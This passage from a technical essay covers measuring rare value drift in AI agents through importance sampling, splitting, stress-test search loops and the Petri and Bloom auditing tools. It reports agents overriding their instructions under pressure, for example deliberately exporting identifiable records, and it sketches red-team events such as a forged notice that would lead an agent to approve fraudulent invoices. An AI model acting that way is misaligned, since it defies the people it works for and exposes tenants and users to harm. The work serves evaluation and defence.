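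Some events depend on what the agent does, as when a curt reply makes a tenant hostile. The real rate then varies with the agent's behaviour, so a single m₀ is wrong. Researchers can avoid the problem by injecting only events the agent doesn't cause and letting its replies determine what follows.

The weights also don't correct for the shortened length. If researchers set m₀ for crises to 0.1, the weighted result describes a six-day deployment. If they set it to 3, the result describes six days of work with six months' worth of crises.

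### What the weights cost

Raising the rate produces more events, but unequal weights waste some of the runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two effects. If μ is the real probability of an outcome and r is the share of sampled runs in which it occurs, the variance of an estimate from N runs is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term measures how scarce the outcome is in the sample. In the second term, χ² is zero if the sample contains the different ways of reaching the outcome in their real proportions, and it grows as the sample's proportions move away from the real ones. The square root of the variance, divided by μ, is the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a share of the true value. The number of runs required for a relative standard error of 20% is the sum in the brackets divided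 by 0.04.

In the example, an event reaches 3% of deployments and changes the agent a fifth of the time.

| Design | Share of runs with a changed agent | Scarcity term | Unevenness term | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate | 0.6% | 166 | 0 | about 4,200 |
| One event per run on average, weighted | 18% | 4.5 | 7.4 | about 300 |
| Three events per run on average, weighted | 45% | 1.2 | 29.5 | about 770 |
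| Exactly one event in every run, multiplied by 0.03 | 20% | 4 | 0 | 100 |

Averaging three events per run produces the most changed agents but needs more than twice as many runs as averaging one. In real deployments, nearly every agent that the event changes has met it exactly once, so only laboratory runs with exactly one event resemble those deployments. With an average of m₁ events per run, the share of such runs is m₁e^(−m₁), which peaks at 37% when m₁ = 1 and falls to 15% when m₁ = 3. The correction gives runs with several events weights close to zero.

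The most efficient design gives every run exactly one event. All changed agents then get equal weight, and the 100 runs are needed only to measure the 20%. This design ignores deployments with two or more events, which are only about one in 70 of those with any event.

These figures hold only if no agent changes without the event. If 5% of agents change without the event and 25% change after it, the event still adds 20 percentage points, but measuring that increase to within 20% of its value takes about 147 runs with the event and 147 without.

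Weights are more useful when deployments contain several events, when researchers vary several kinds of event at once to see how they combine, or when a simulator has already produced runs with random events. The housing agent meets three crises on average, so if laboratory runs also average three, every weight is 1 and the count needs no correction.

If researchers inject an average of three crises per run and then weight back to the natural rate of one in 12,000 tasks, a handful of runs largely determine the result. At the natural rate, a run of 1,200 tasks averages 0.1 crises, so m₀ = 0.1 and m₁ = 3. Out of 100 runs, about five will contain no crisis. Each of those has a weight of 18.2, and together they carry 90% of the total weight. About 15 runs with one crisis carry another 9%, and the other 80 share less than half a percent.

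The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If the number of events per run follows a Poisson distribution, and we raise its mean from m₀ to m₁ and reweight the results to correct for it, the effective sample size from N runs averages about N × e^(−(m₁ − m₀)²/m₁). Raising the mean from 0.1 to 3 gives an effective sample size of about 6 per 100 runs, while raising it from 0.03 to 1 gives about 39.

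A study with a high effective sample size can still be uninformative. A hundred runs at the real rate have equal weights and an effective sample size of 100, but they may not contain a single event. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate the effective sample size twice, over all samples and over only those in which the outcome occurred. Researchers studying drift should report both, along with the average weight. If the average is far from 1, the sample is missing some kind of run. For example, if the expected number of crises per run is 0.1 at the real rate and 3 at the raised rate, there is a 36% chance that all 20 runs in a set contain a crisis, and the average weight then drops to about 0.1.

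One remedy is to pool samples from several distributions and weight each sample against the mixture. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method, called umbrella sampling, from the physical sciences. If half of the housing agent's runs use the real mean of 0.1 and half use 3, the denominator of each weight is the average of the run's probabilities under the two means, so no weight can exceed 2. The effective sample size rises from 6 to about 56 per 100 runs. The runs at the real rate mostly contain no crisis, so they can also serve as the comparison group.

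### Copying promising runs

Splitting methods do not change the event rates. Researchers pause a set of runs partway, make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome, and drop some of the others. They then reduce the weight of each copy so that the total weight stays the same.

Suppose 100 housing agents each start with a weight of 0.01. At task 400, four of them have begun to waive identity checks on probes, and 96 have not. The researchers then continue each group with 50 runs. The four have a combined weight of 0.04, so each of their 50 runs gets 0.0008, and each of the 50 runs from the 96 gets 0.0192. If ten of the runs from the four end with a lasting change and none of the other runs do, the estimated rate of lasting change is 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%.

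Huber and Kim introduced the weighted ensemble method for physical simulations in 1996. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause a model at intervals while it writes, group the unfinished responses, and copy some and drop others. They prove that the resulting estimate of a rare event's probability is correct on average regardless of the grouping, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

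The choice of groups strongly affects the precision of the weighted ensemble. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued an opening about a strange cabinet, and the rare outcome was a toxic story. Direct sampling of about a million stories put the probability of that outcome at 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version of the weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. It grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, probably because the first words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Random groups were 0.18 times as efficient as direct sampling and produced an estimate of zero about nine times in ten.

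The potential gain is larger when an outcome develops in clear steps. If a one-in-1,000 drift has three stages, and a tenth of the runs that enter each stage complete it, direct sampling would need about 25,000 runs to estimate the drift's rate with a 20% relative standard error. Splitting would need about 675 partial runs per stage, or about 2,000 in total, if the copies behaved independently.

Nobody seems to have tried splitting on value drift. Researchers would have to copy the whole state of a run, including the agent's notes, the tenancy files and any pending messages. They would also need a quick measurement that predicts later drift, such as a probe score at task 400, and the results on toxic stories suggest that a bad predictor is worse than none. Most importantly, the drift must show early signs, which fits the view that it is gradual. If a single night reorders the agent's priorities,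 no early sign shows which runs to copy, and splitting leaves such nights as rare as before. Researchers could still inject the event and then split the runs that follow, which would help if the event only occasionally starts a slow change.

Because the method samples only from the original system, researchers can reuse its runs after changing their definition of the outcome. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling from another story opening and re-estimated the probability from the same samples. At the lowest threshold, estimates from the versions that used internal activations were within about 2% of the reference, while estimates from two methods that had trained or steered the sampling towards the original outcome were about 60% too low. Reusing runs would help in a drift study, where researchers may well decide which changes count as harmful only after reading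 the runs.

### Estimating the rare outputs of a fixed model

Most of the 2026 work applying these methods to language models estimates how often a model with fixed weights and no memory produces a rare output. It does not measure whether an event changes the model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. When its answers were sampled randomly, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries.

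One method for estimating the probability of a rare harmful answer samples from an unsafe version of the model, created by steering its activations, the internal signals it computes while reading and writing. The method then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The estimates vary greatly with the wording of the question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%.

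Yang and colleagues reach rarer outputs by changing the weights of the model they sample from. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. The penalty grows when the effective sample size drops below a target. The method doesn't need examples of the rare output, only a signal that tends to rise as the output becomes more likely.

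They tested the method on more than 300 events, mostly whether a particular token appeared in a short text, because they could calculate the true probability of such events independently. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. For tokens with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. The individual estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion texts to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

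A third approach measures a failure where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start from a model that has had extra training to make a failure rare. One such failure is comparing secret tokens in a way that leaks timing information. They reverse the effect of that training, and go beyond it, until the failure is frequent. Then they measure how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes and extrapolate linearly back to the starting model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labelled samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 100,000.

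Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They use a form of adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare outcome into a sequence of less rare stages and sets each threshold from the samples. They run it on the model's activations because searches over text often find no triggering input and give an estimate of zero. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the best existing method in the one- and four-layer models, and the two nearly tied in the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the existing method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

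Angell and colleagues outline an extension to conversations, in which a simulated user replies to the model. The weight becomes the product of the model's probability ratios over all turns, because the simulated user is the same in both settings and its probabilities cancel. In the run weight for triggering events, the agent's probabilities cancel instead, and the events' probabilities remain.

Researchers could in principle multiply such ratios over a whole compressed run, but the resulting weights would be useless. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens per task, or 600,000 in a run, and the steered and original models' probabilities for each token differ by about 1% in random directions. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 7.7 (0.01 × √600,000), so weights would typically differ by factors of thousands and the effective sample size would be close to zero. Weighting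 only the events avoids this problem because a run contains only a few of them.

The estimators can still be useful for probes. Suppose the housing agent approves a fraudulent invoice once in 10,000 attempts before the event and once in 1,000 afterwards. Despite the tenfold increase, 100 ordinary probes of a frozen copy from each side of the event would probably include no such approvals. A researcher with access to the weights could steer the two copies and estimate both rates from a few hundred samples. Without such access, researchers would have to use the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues.

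### Estimates that are too low without looking wrong

An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average, but that average may depend on draws so rare that they will not occur in any study. Arief and colleagues prove this for a number x drawn from a standard bell curve, where failure means that x is either very high or very low. If failure means x is above 3 or below −2.4, its total probability is 0.95%. When researchers sample from a bell curve centred on 3 instead, about half of their draws are failures, and the estimate quickly settles at 0.13%, the probability of the high side alone. A draw below −2.4 would have a weight of around 120,000 and would correct the estimate, but it occurs about once in 30 million draws. Without one, the estimate is seven times too low even though its apparent error is small.

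Arief and colleagues warn that splitting carries the same danger, since the copies may all descend from a few runs that explored one route to failure. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because researchers compute it only from the samples they have. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem with their own method, where the observed weights can look stable while unobserved routes carry much of the probability.

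In a drift study, the missing region would usually be a kind of event. Suppose researchers raise the rate of crises but leave demands from managers, like the one about the gas-safety records, at their natural rate. If the agent meets 0.6 such demands per deployment on average, only about two in 100 compressed runs will contain one. The weights would look normal because researchers calculate them from the crises, but the result would leave out most of the harm that the demands cause.

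A similar error can occur when the same event takes several forms. Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation with weighting on their amplified samples. Weighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes one form. For whole functions, which can fail in several ways, weighting was sometimes far off because amplification did not always reproduce every kind of failure. An agent that becomes lax about identity checks after a crisis might also become overcautious, and a study designed around one of these changes may rarely produce the other.

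Arief and colleagues' remedy is to learn a region that certainly contains every failure and estimate its probability, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The method depends on geometric assumptions that a set of written messages does not satisfy, so researchers studying agents have to use weaker checks. They can repeat the estimate with a different mix of events and see whether it changes, and they can keep some runs at real event rates with unfiltered tasks from the logs. They should also state that the total covers only the event types they injected.

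### Adding up the event types

Injection gives the chance that one event of a given type changes the agent. The logs give how many such events to expect in a deployment. If the expected number of type j is m_j and the chance of lasting change per event is c_j, the expected number of lasting changes is the sum over types

D = m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + m₃c₃ + …

Each subscript refers to a type of event. If events act independently, the chance that at least one of them changes the agent is 1 − e^(−D). This excludes any drift from ordinary work, which the no-event runs measure. The sum also assumes that a second event has the same effect as the first, which researchers need separate runs to check.

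For the housing agent, suppose the old log of 60,000 messages contains one demand to falsify records as well as five crises, and that three of 100 similar associations received a hostile invoice within six months. The effects in this example are invented.

| Event | Expected per deployment | Chance of lasting change | Contribution | Contribution over the 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
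| Crisis | 3 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Demand to falsify records | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.002 to 0.33 |
| Hostile invoice | 0.03 | 20% | 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.018 |

The total is 0.216, so about 19% of deployments would end with a lasting change. The hostile invoice has the strongest effect but contributes less than 3% of the total. On the best estimate, the demand is less than half as important as the crisis, but the log contains only one demand, so it could matter as much as the crisis or hardly at all.

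The table also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs among the event types. If each run contains one event, the estimated total is most precise when the number of runs for each type is proportional to m_j × √(c_j(1 − c_j)). That gives the crises about 77% of the runs, the demands 21% and the invoices just over 1%. Researchers who want to study the invoices for their own sake, perhaps because a single approval could be very expensive, will need more invoice runs.

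*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for chatbots, estimating how likely a breach of safety policy is when a stated fraction of users are trying to cause one. For fractions of one in 1,000 or more, its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. When hostile users are very rare, most of the error comes from harmless requests that the method mistakes for breaches. Drift studies at real rates have the same problem. If 0.6% of agents truly change and a grader wrongly flags another 0.5%, the measured rate is nearly double the true rate. Comparing runs with and without an injected event largely removes this error, because the false flags appear in both groups.

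The uncertainty in the total usually comes from the rates. For independent estimates, the relative error of a product is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors. A rate estimated from three hostile invoices has a relative standard error of 1/√3, or 58%, and a 20% effect estimated from 100 injected runs has one of 20%. The error of their product is about 61%. Unlimited laboratory runs would reduce it only to 58%, while records from 400 associations, containing 12 hostile invoices, would reduce it to 35% with no further runs.

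The exception is weak effects, for which more injected runs are at first as valuable as more records. The five crises in the log give a relative error of 45% in the crisis rate, and 100 injected runs would measure a 5% effect with a relative error of 44%. With 500 runs the error in the effect falls to about 19%, and after that the association would gain more from reading old messages to find more crises.

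## Searching for the events that do most damage

The estimate of 0.216 lasting changes per deployment covers only the three kinds of event the researchers thought of. A fourth kind, or an unusually harmful version of one of the three, could matter more than all three together. Researchers can look for such cases with a stress test, a deliberate search for events that produce a bad outcome, regardless of how often they occur.

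A stress test looks for the kind of event with the highest chance of causing lasting change when it occurs, so it would rank the hostile invoice ahead of the crisis. The expected frequency of each kind matters only in deciding which events are plausible enough to try.

### The search loop

The search repeats four steps: propose an event, run the agent through it, measure the change, and revise the event. For the housing agent, researchers might start with the manager who wants forty gas-safety records backdated. They specify the event as they would for any injection, give it to ten copies of the agent, and later probe each copy to see whether it will falsify a different record. If two copies do, the researchers change one detail, so that the manager now claims an engineer did the checks and lost the paperwork. If four copies then falsify a record, the researchers base the next revision on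 the new version. Developing several unrelated events in parallel helps, because a search that always revises the most damaging event so far may never try a different kind of event.

Small changes to an event can change how much harm it does. In their permission experiment, Liang and colleagues had the user tell the agent to stop asking for confirmation. They also tested a version in which the user asked it to prioritise speed instead. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the speed request to the current task. The speed request did less harm than the permission in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a set of coding tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have run its own safety check. It acted unsafely in 72% of those cases after the speed request and 66% after the permission.

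The loop also tends to make the selected event look worse than it is, because researchers pick the event with the worst score and part of that score is luck. Suppose 40 candidate events each have a 10% chance of making the agent fail, and each gets ten trials. There is a 40% chance that at least one event will produce four or more failures and look at least four times as dangerous as it is. Researchers therefore need to test the selected event again on fresh runs and report only the second result.

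### Why each trial is expensive

A search for bad replies needs one exchange per trial, so 200 candidate events with ten trials each take 2,000 exchanges. A search for lasting change also needs ordinary tasks after each event. If each trial includes 1,000 of these tasks, the same 2,000 trials take two million tasks, or about 56 full deployments.

Parallel runs shorten each round, but the rounds must still happen in sequence because each revision depends on the previous result. At two minutes a task, 1,000 tasks run one after another take 33 hours, and ten such rounds take two weeks. Longer histories take more time. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, simulates a quarter of a year's use with an average of 1,991 sessions per person and about 16 turns per session. Following one candidate event through such a history would take about 31,000 turns. Zhu and colleagues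 built shorter test runs, of roughly 120,000 to 450,000 tokens, but even these are better suited to assessing a finished agent once than to repeated use in a search.

Three cheaper tests can stand in for a long run.

- Researchers can run the event, take the note that the agent writes, and load it into a fresh session with an unrelated task, as Liang and colleagues did. This overstates the effect on an agent that has to search its notes and might not retrieve this one.
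- They can add an ordinary conversation between the event and the fresh session. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) did this with agents that pick up social content during background activity. After the exposure and some normal conversation, the agent received a standard request to save its memory, which did not single out the content, and then began a new session. A separate test in the original session measured the short-term effect.
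- They can skip the event and write the memory themselves. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), each trial was a new session with one question, the same ten search results and a memory that the agent could not edit. Only the memory's contents differed between conditions. Researchers could search through many possible notes this way and then look for an event that would lead the agent to write the worst one. Such an event may not exist.

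If a short stand-in for a full run takes ten tasks, screening 200 candidate events with ten copies each takes 20,000 tasks, 1% of what full-length trials would take. Researchers then run the worst few at full length. The screen will miss changes that start small and grow, and it will select some events whose notes would be diluted or overwritten by later work. Researchers can estimate how much the screen misses by running a few of the rejected candidates at full length.

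### Petri and Bloom

Language models can do much of the proposing and revising. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Petri 3.0 was released at the same time.

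Petri uses three models. An auditor plays the user and simulates the target's surroundings, the target is the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes more than 170 built-in seeds (short scenario descriptions) and 38 dimensions that the judge scores from 1 to 10. In one seed, the auditor plays someone near the start of a manic episode who seeks the target's support for destructive plans. When the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach, so Petri runs the search loop inside a single conversation. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target in its real software, with its real system prompt and tools, while the auditor supplies the tools' results.

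Bloom starts from a behaviour instead of a scenario. Given a description such as "the assistant validates a user's delusions", it writes scenarios and a scoring guide, then runs the scenarios with Petri's machinery. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists over 20 built-in behaviours and lets researchers generate variations of each scenario, for example with more emotional pressure. Five scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 conversations. Meridian Labs recommends Petri for exploring or testing particular scenarios and Bloom for studying one behaviour in depth.

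Neither Petri nor Bloom appears to cover change across sessions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit as one multi-turn conversation that a judge then scores. The default limit is 30 turns in Petri and 15 in Bloom. One of Bloom's built-in behaviours is an assistant growing ever more peppy, but only within a conversation. Meridian Labs' release notes through version 3.0.9 mention no persistent memory feature.

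Researchers could still build one. The main audit function in Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* accepts a custom target, so they could use the housing agent, with its notes, as the target. They would have to make a rollback restore the notes as well as the conversation, or the agent would remember attempts that the auditor had erased. They would also need a new scoring method, since a judge reading only one transcript cannot see a difference between matched runs.

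Petri's improvisation also makes measurement harder. By default the auditor invents the data, the user's replies and even the target's software in each run, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out, so two runs of the same scenario are hard to compare. For drift studies, it makes sense to let the auditor find a promising event, then fix the event's text and rules and test that version in matched runs.

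### Which pressures move an agent

One study of coding agents suggests starting the search with what the agent already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, then added code comments arguing for the opposite. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values: utility and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security.

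Each run consisted of 12 programming requests in random order. In one experiment, the agent's instructions required it to send raw user records to a data pipeline under an authorised agreement. In the reverse experiment, it had to anonymise them. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a mandatory notice that cited auditors, warned of major fines and threatened to report violations to a vice-president. The researchers ran both experiments with and without the pressure from these comments, ten times for each model. They checked compliance by searching the code for fixed patterns, such as the anonymising option being set to true, because a model acting as judge was less consistent.

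GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke instructions that favoured utility much more readily than instructions that favoured privacy, which they almost never broke. When the instruction favoured utility and comments argued for privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the instruction to almost always breaking it, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly. Both also increasingly broke the instruction to write passwords into the code once comments raised security objections. When comments urged GPT-5 mini to choose security over efficiency, it broke its instruction in every run by the ninth request, while the other two models mostly followed theirs.

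Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception on privacy. When comments argued that identifiable records were useful, it intentionally exported them against its instructions and told the user it had done so. A stress test that pushed only towards privacy would have shown no deliberate violations, and the model would have looked stable.

Violations tended to increase over a run, particularly under pressure. Requests came in random order, so the increase was not simply due to harder tasks coming later. However, the number of hostile comments and the length of the history grew together, and Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little causal analysis. Some violations without pressure may have been mistakes, since the model judge did not find them intentional. The score excludes refusals, so an agent that began refusing requests would not register as drifting.

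The agents were not tested in a fresh session with the comments removed, so the study shows how they behave under pressure but not whether the change lasts. It also used three small, fast models. Still, it suggests that an attacker in the search should appeal to the agent's values. The housing agent might resist a blunt order to approve invoices but accept a forged notice claiming that sending suspicious ones to a human breaches contractors' privacy. Because violations built up, the search should also test repeated events as well as single ones.

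### Measuring the tail from outside

Most searches find bad cases without estimating how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that does both for single replies. RareTrap only needs to send prompts and read responses, so it works on commercial models whose weights and internal signals are private.

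RareTrap first defines a distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a small open model's vocabulary to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The prompts need not resemble anything a user would write, but anyone can draw from the same distribution. The method then scores each response for severity, for example by its length, since runaway responses use a lot of compute.

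It reaches the rare cases by subset simulation, a splitting method like those described earlier. From 1,000 random prompts it keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small random changes to those 100 until it has 900 more draws, rejecting any change that makes the response shorter than the shortest one it kept. Then it keeps the tenth of the new set with the longest responses and repeats. Each stage covers a tenth of the probability of the one before, so if three stages precede the target and a share s of the final set reaches it, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × s.

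For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, 2,243 and finally 6,000. Using 3,700 calls to the model, the method estimated that about 1 prompt in 4,300 leads to a response that long. On average, 3,700 random prompts would produce fewer than one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, about 1 prompt in 76 led to a response of at least 20,000 tokens, nearly always because hidden reasoning used up the whole budget.

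In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimate fell within the direct sample's 95% interval, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. Changing the small model that shapes the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

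Applying the method to drift would take thousands of runs, so researchers would need to use a short trial in place of each full deployment. At ten tasks per trial, 3,700 trials take 37,000 tasks, about as many as one full deployment. They would replace the random tokens with a distribution over features of real events, such as the sender's seniority and the urgency of the request, with ranges taken from the logs. They would also need a finely graded score, because Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias the estimate. Counting failures out of ten probes would produce many ties.

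### What a damaging event proves

Suppose the forged privacy notice changes 8 of 20 housing agents in fresh full-length runs, while none of 20 changes without it. This shows that the notice can damage this version of the agent, which is reason enough to repair the agent and add the notice to future tests.

The result doesn't show how often agents change in use, because the researchers chose the event for the damage it did. The same limit applies to the probe set that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built partly from known failures, and to *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). *Bloom* reports how frequent and severe a behaviour is across generated scenarios, and that frequency depends on which scenarios the tool writes.

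To estimate how often a harmful event will occur, researchers can remove its features one at a time and see which ones it needs. Suppose a harmful message has three features that occur independently in 1 in 50, 1 in 20 and 1 in 100 tasks. In a deployment of 36,000 tasks, all three should occur together about 0.36 times. If the message does the same harm without the last feature, the expected number rises to 36. Real features often occur together, so it is better to count matching messages in the logs than to multiply the features' separate rates.

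Even if the association's 60,000 old messages contain nothing like the forged notice, by the rule of three there could still be up to 1.8 such messages per deployment. If each has a 40% chance of causing lasting change, they could add up to 0.72 to the expected total, more than three times the 0.216 from the listed events. Past frequency is also a poor guide if a fraudster can run the same search, because he will send the message once he finds that it works.

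### What a failed search is worth

If researchers draw 300 events at random from a known distribution and none causes a lasting change, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of events that reliably do. A guided search gives no such limit because it does not sample at random. It might have tried only crises when the events that cause lasting changes involve invoices. It might also have tried a harmful event too few times, since ten runs without a change are compatible with a chance of up to 26% per run.

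Researchers can test a search by planting a weakness and seeing whether the search finds it. For example, they could add a hidden instruction that makes the housing agent permanently drop identity checks after a certain kind of message, then ask colleagues who don't know what the message is to find it. Gupta and colleagues did something similar for single conversations when they checked that Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones.

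The more planted weaknesses a search finds, the more its failure to find a damaging event should lower the estimated probability that one exists. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that a damaging event exists or doesn't. If their search finds 80% of planted weaknesses but no damaging event, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to 17%. If it finds only 20% of planted weaknesses, the probability falls to 44%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so 17% is probably too low.

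A search can also be useless because the event it finds will never happen. Petri has an optional filter that screens the auditor's messages for realism, and a housing officer could reject absurd events by hand. But whether an event is too unlikely to matter depends on the number of agents in use. An event that occurs once in 10 million tasks will occur on average 0.0036 times in one association's deployment and 3.6 times across 1,000 such deployments.

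### Dividing the budget

Eshra and colleagues use a two-stage rule that also suits this problem. They first send 200 prompts. If at least 20 trigger the behaviour, they report that share and stop; otherwise, they start the search. Similarly, drift researchers can measure the events they know about until more runs add little, then use their remaining runs to search for others.

That point depends on the logs. Suppose the base rate of an event comes from k logged cases and each event has a chance c of changing the agent. The relative error of the base rate, 1/√k, equals that of the effect after n injected runs, √((1 − c)/(cn)), when

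n = k(1 − c)/c

The laboratory is the larger source of error until the runs reach this number, after which the logs are. For crises, with five logged cases and an assumed 5% effect, n is 95. The formula gives only 9 runs for the demand to falsify records and 12 for the hostile invoice, so a minimum of 20 runs for each type is sensible. The researchers can make a first guess at c from a pilot. A budget of 300 runs of 1,200 tasks would be divided as follows.

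| Use | Runs |
|---|---|
| Crises | 95 |
| Demands to falsify records | 20 |
| Hostile invoices | 20 |
| No-event runs, for comparison with all the others | 45 |
| Screening 200 candidate events with a ten-task stand-in | 17 |
| Four worst candidates, 20 full runs each | 80 |
| One full run each for 23 candidates that passed the screen | 23 |

This allocates 180 runs to estimating rates and 120 to the search. Using all 300 runs on crises would reduce the error in the estimate of their contribution only from 63% to 51%.

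The rule needs adjusting in extreme cases. An association with 50 logged crises would need 950 runs to match the precision of its logs, which would leave nothing for the search, so the association should reserve a minimum for it, perhaps a quarter of the budget. Where attackers choose the events, or where one changed agent could do irreversible harm, more than half the budget should go to the search. If the search confirms a new event, researchers should add it to the list as a fourth type, then go back to the old messages and count how often it occurred.

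## How oversampling changes the agent being measured

An injected event shows how the agent reacts, but it also becomes part of the agent's experience. A single crisis in 1,200 tasks is already ten times the natural rate, and researchers often inject more, either to restore the three crises of a full deployment or to test whether repetition matters. An agent that learns from its work then learns from far too many crises, so the oversampling itself may have caused any drift at the end of the run.

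### Traces that add up

Suppose a crisis leaves a trace in the agent's notes that is worth one unit when fresh. Later notes gradually bury it, so it has a half-life of 4,000 tasks. If crises come 12,000 tasks apart, each trace goes through three half-lives and falls to an eighth before the next crisis. Just after the third crisis, the total is

1 + 1/8 + 1/64 = 1.14

In a compressed run with crises 400 tasks apart, each trace has had only a tenth of a half-life to fade:

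1 + 2^(−0.1) + 2^(−0.2) = 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 = 2.80

If the agent begins to waive identity checks once the total passes 2, the compressed run drifts. The real deployment never would, because its total levels off at 1.14, even if a crisis occurs every 12,000 tasks indefinitely.

Real crises are less regular than this. If three of them fall at random points in 36,000 tasks, they are close enough together for the total trace strength to pass 2 in about one deployment in ten. The total passes 2 in every compressed run with three crises, because no trace can lose more than 19% of its strength in 1,200 tasks. Even with crises 600 tasks apart, the total is 2.7. The laboratory would therefore report that all agents drift, when about a tenth of deployed agents do.

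Effects can also saturate. If the first crisis leads the agent to write a rule that it must always wake the duty officer, a second crisis adds nothing. If 20% of agents change after one crisis and 20% after three, researchers who divide the three-crisis figure by three would put the effect of a single crisis at under 7% instead of 20%.

A probe just before the second event can show whether the agent has recovered from the first. If the agent still differs from the no-event run, the second event's trace will add to what remains of the first. The simplest remedy is to use one event per run, but researchers who want to predict the effect of three events must also know how fast the trace fades, and a compressed run is too short to measure that. In the 1,000 tasks after a crisis, a trace with a half-life of 4,000 tasks loses only 16%, which is hard to distinguish from no loss. If the trace were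 permanent, it would build to three times its single-event size in the real deployment and cause drift. A few longer runs can distinguish these cases, because a trace with that half-life should fall to a quarter of its original size after 8,000 ordinary tasks, or about 11 days at two minutes each.

The compressed run also leaves out what the agent does between crises. In 12,000 tasks, or 60 days, the housing agent would write eight or nine weekly digests, and each one might drop the crisis or soften its lesson. Repeated summaries can also exaggerate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how they can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent violates what the user wanted. Researchers can restore this step with little compute by having the agent write eight digests of old, ordinary logs between one crisis and the next, without running the tasks.

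### Notes that crowd out other notes

An agent that searches its memory can read only a few notes per task, so extra crisis notes may displace useful ones. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced an influential scoring rule for choosing which memories to read. The study simulated a town of 25 characters, each with a growing list of memories. A language model rated each memory's importance from 1, for something like brushing teeth, to 10, for something like a break-up. When a character needed to act, the program scored each memory from 0 to 1 on recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, then added the three scores. It multiplied the recency score by 0.995 for every simulated hour since it last retrieved the memory.

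Suppose the housing agent uses this rule when a tenant reports a dripping tap. The importance and relevance scores below are invented.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
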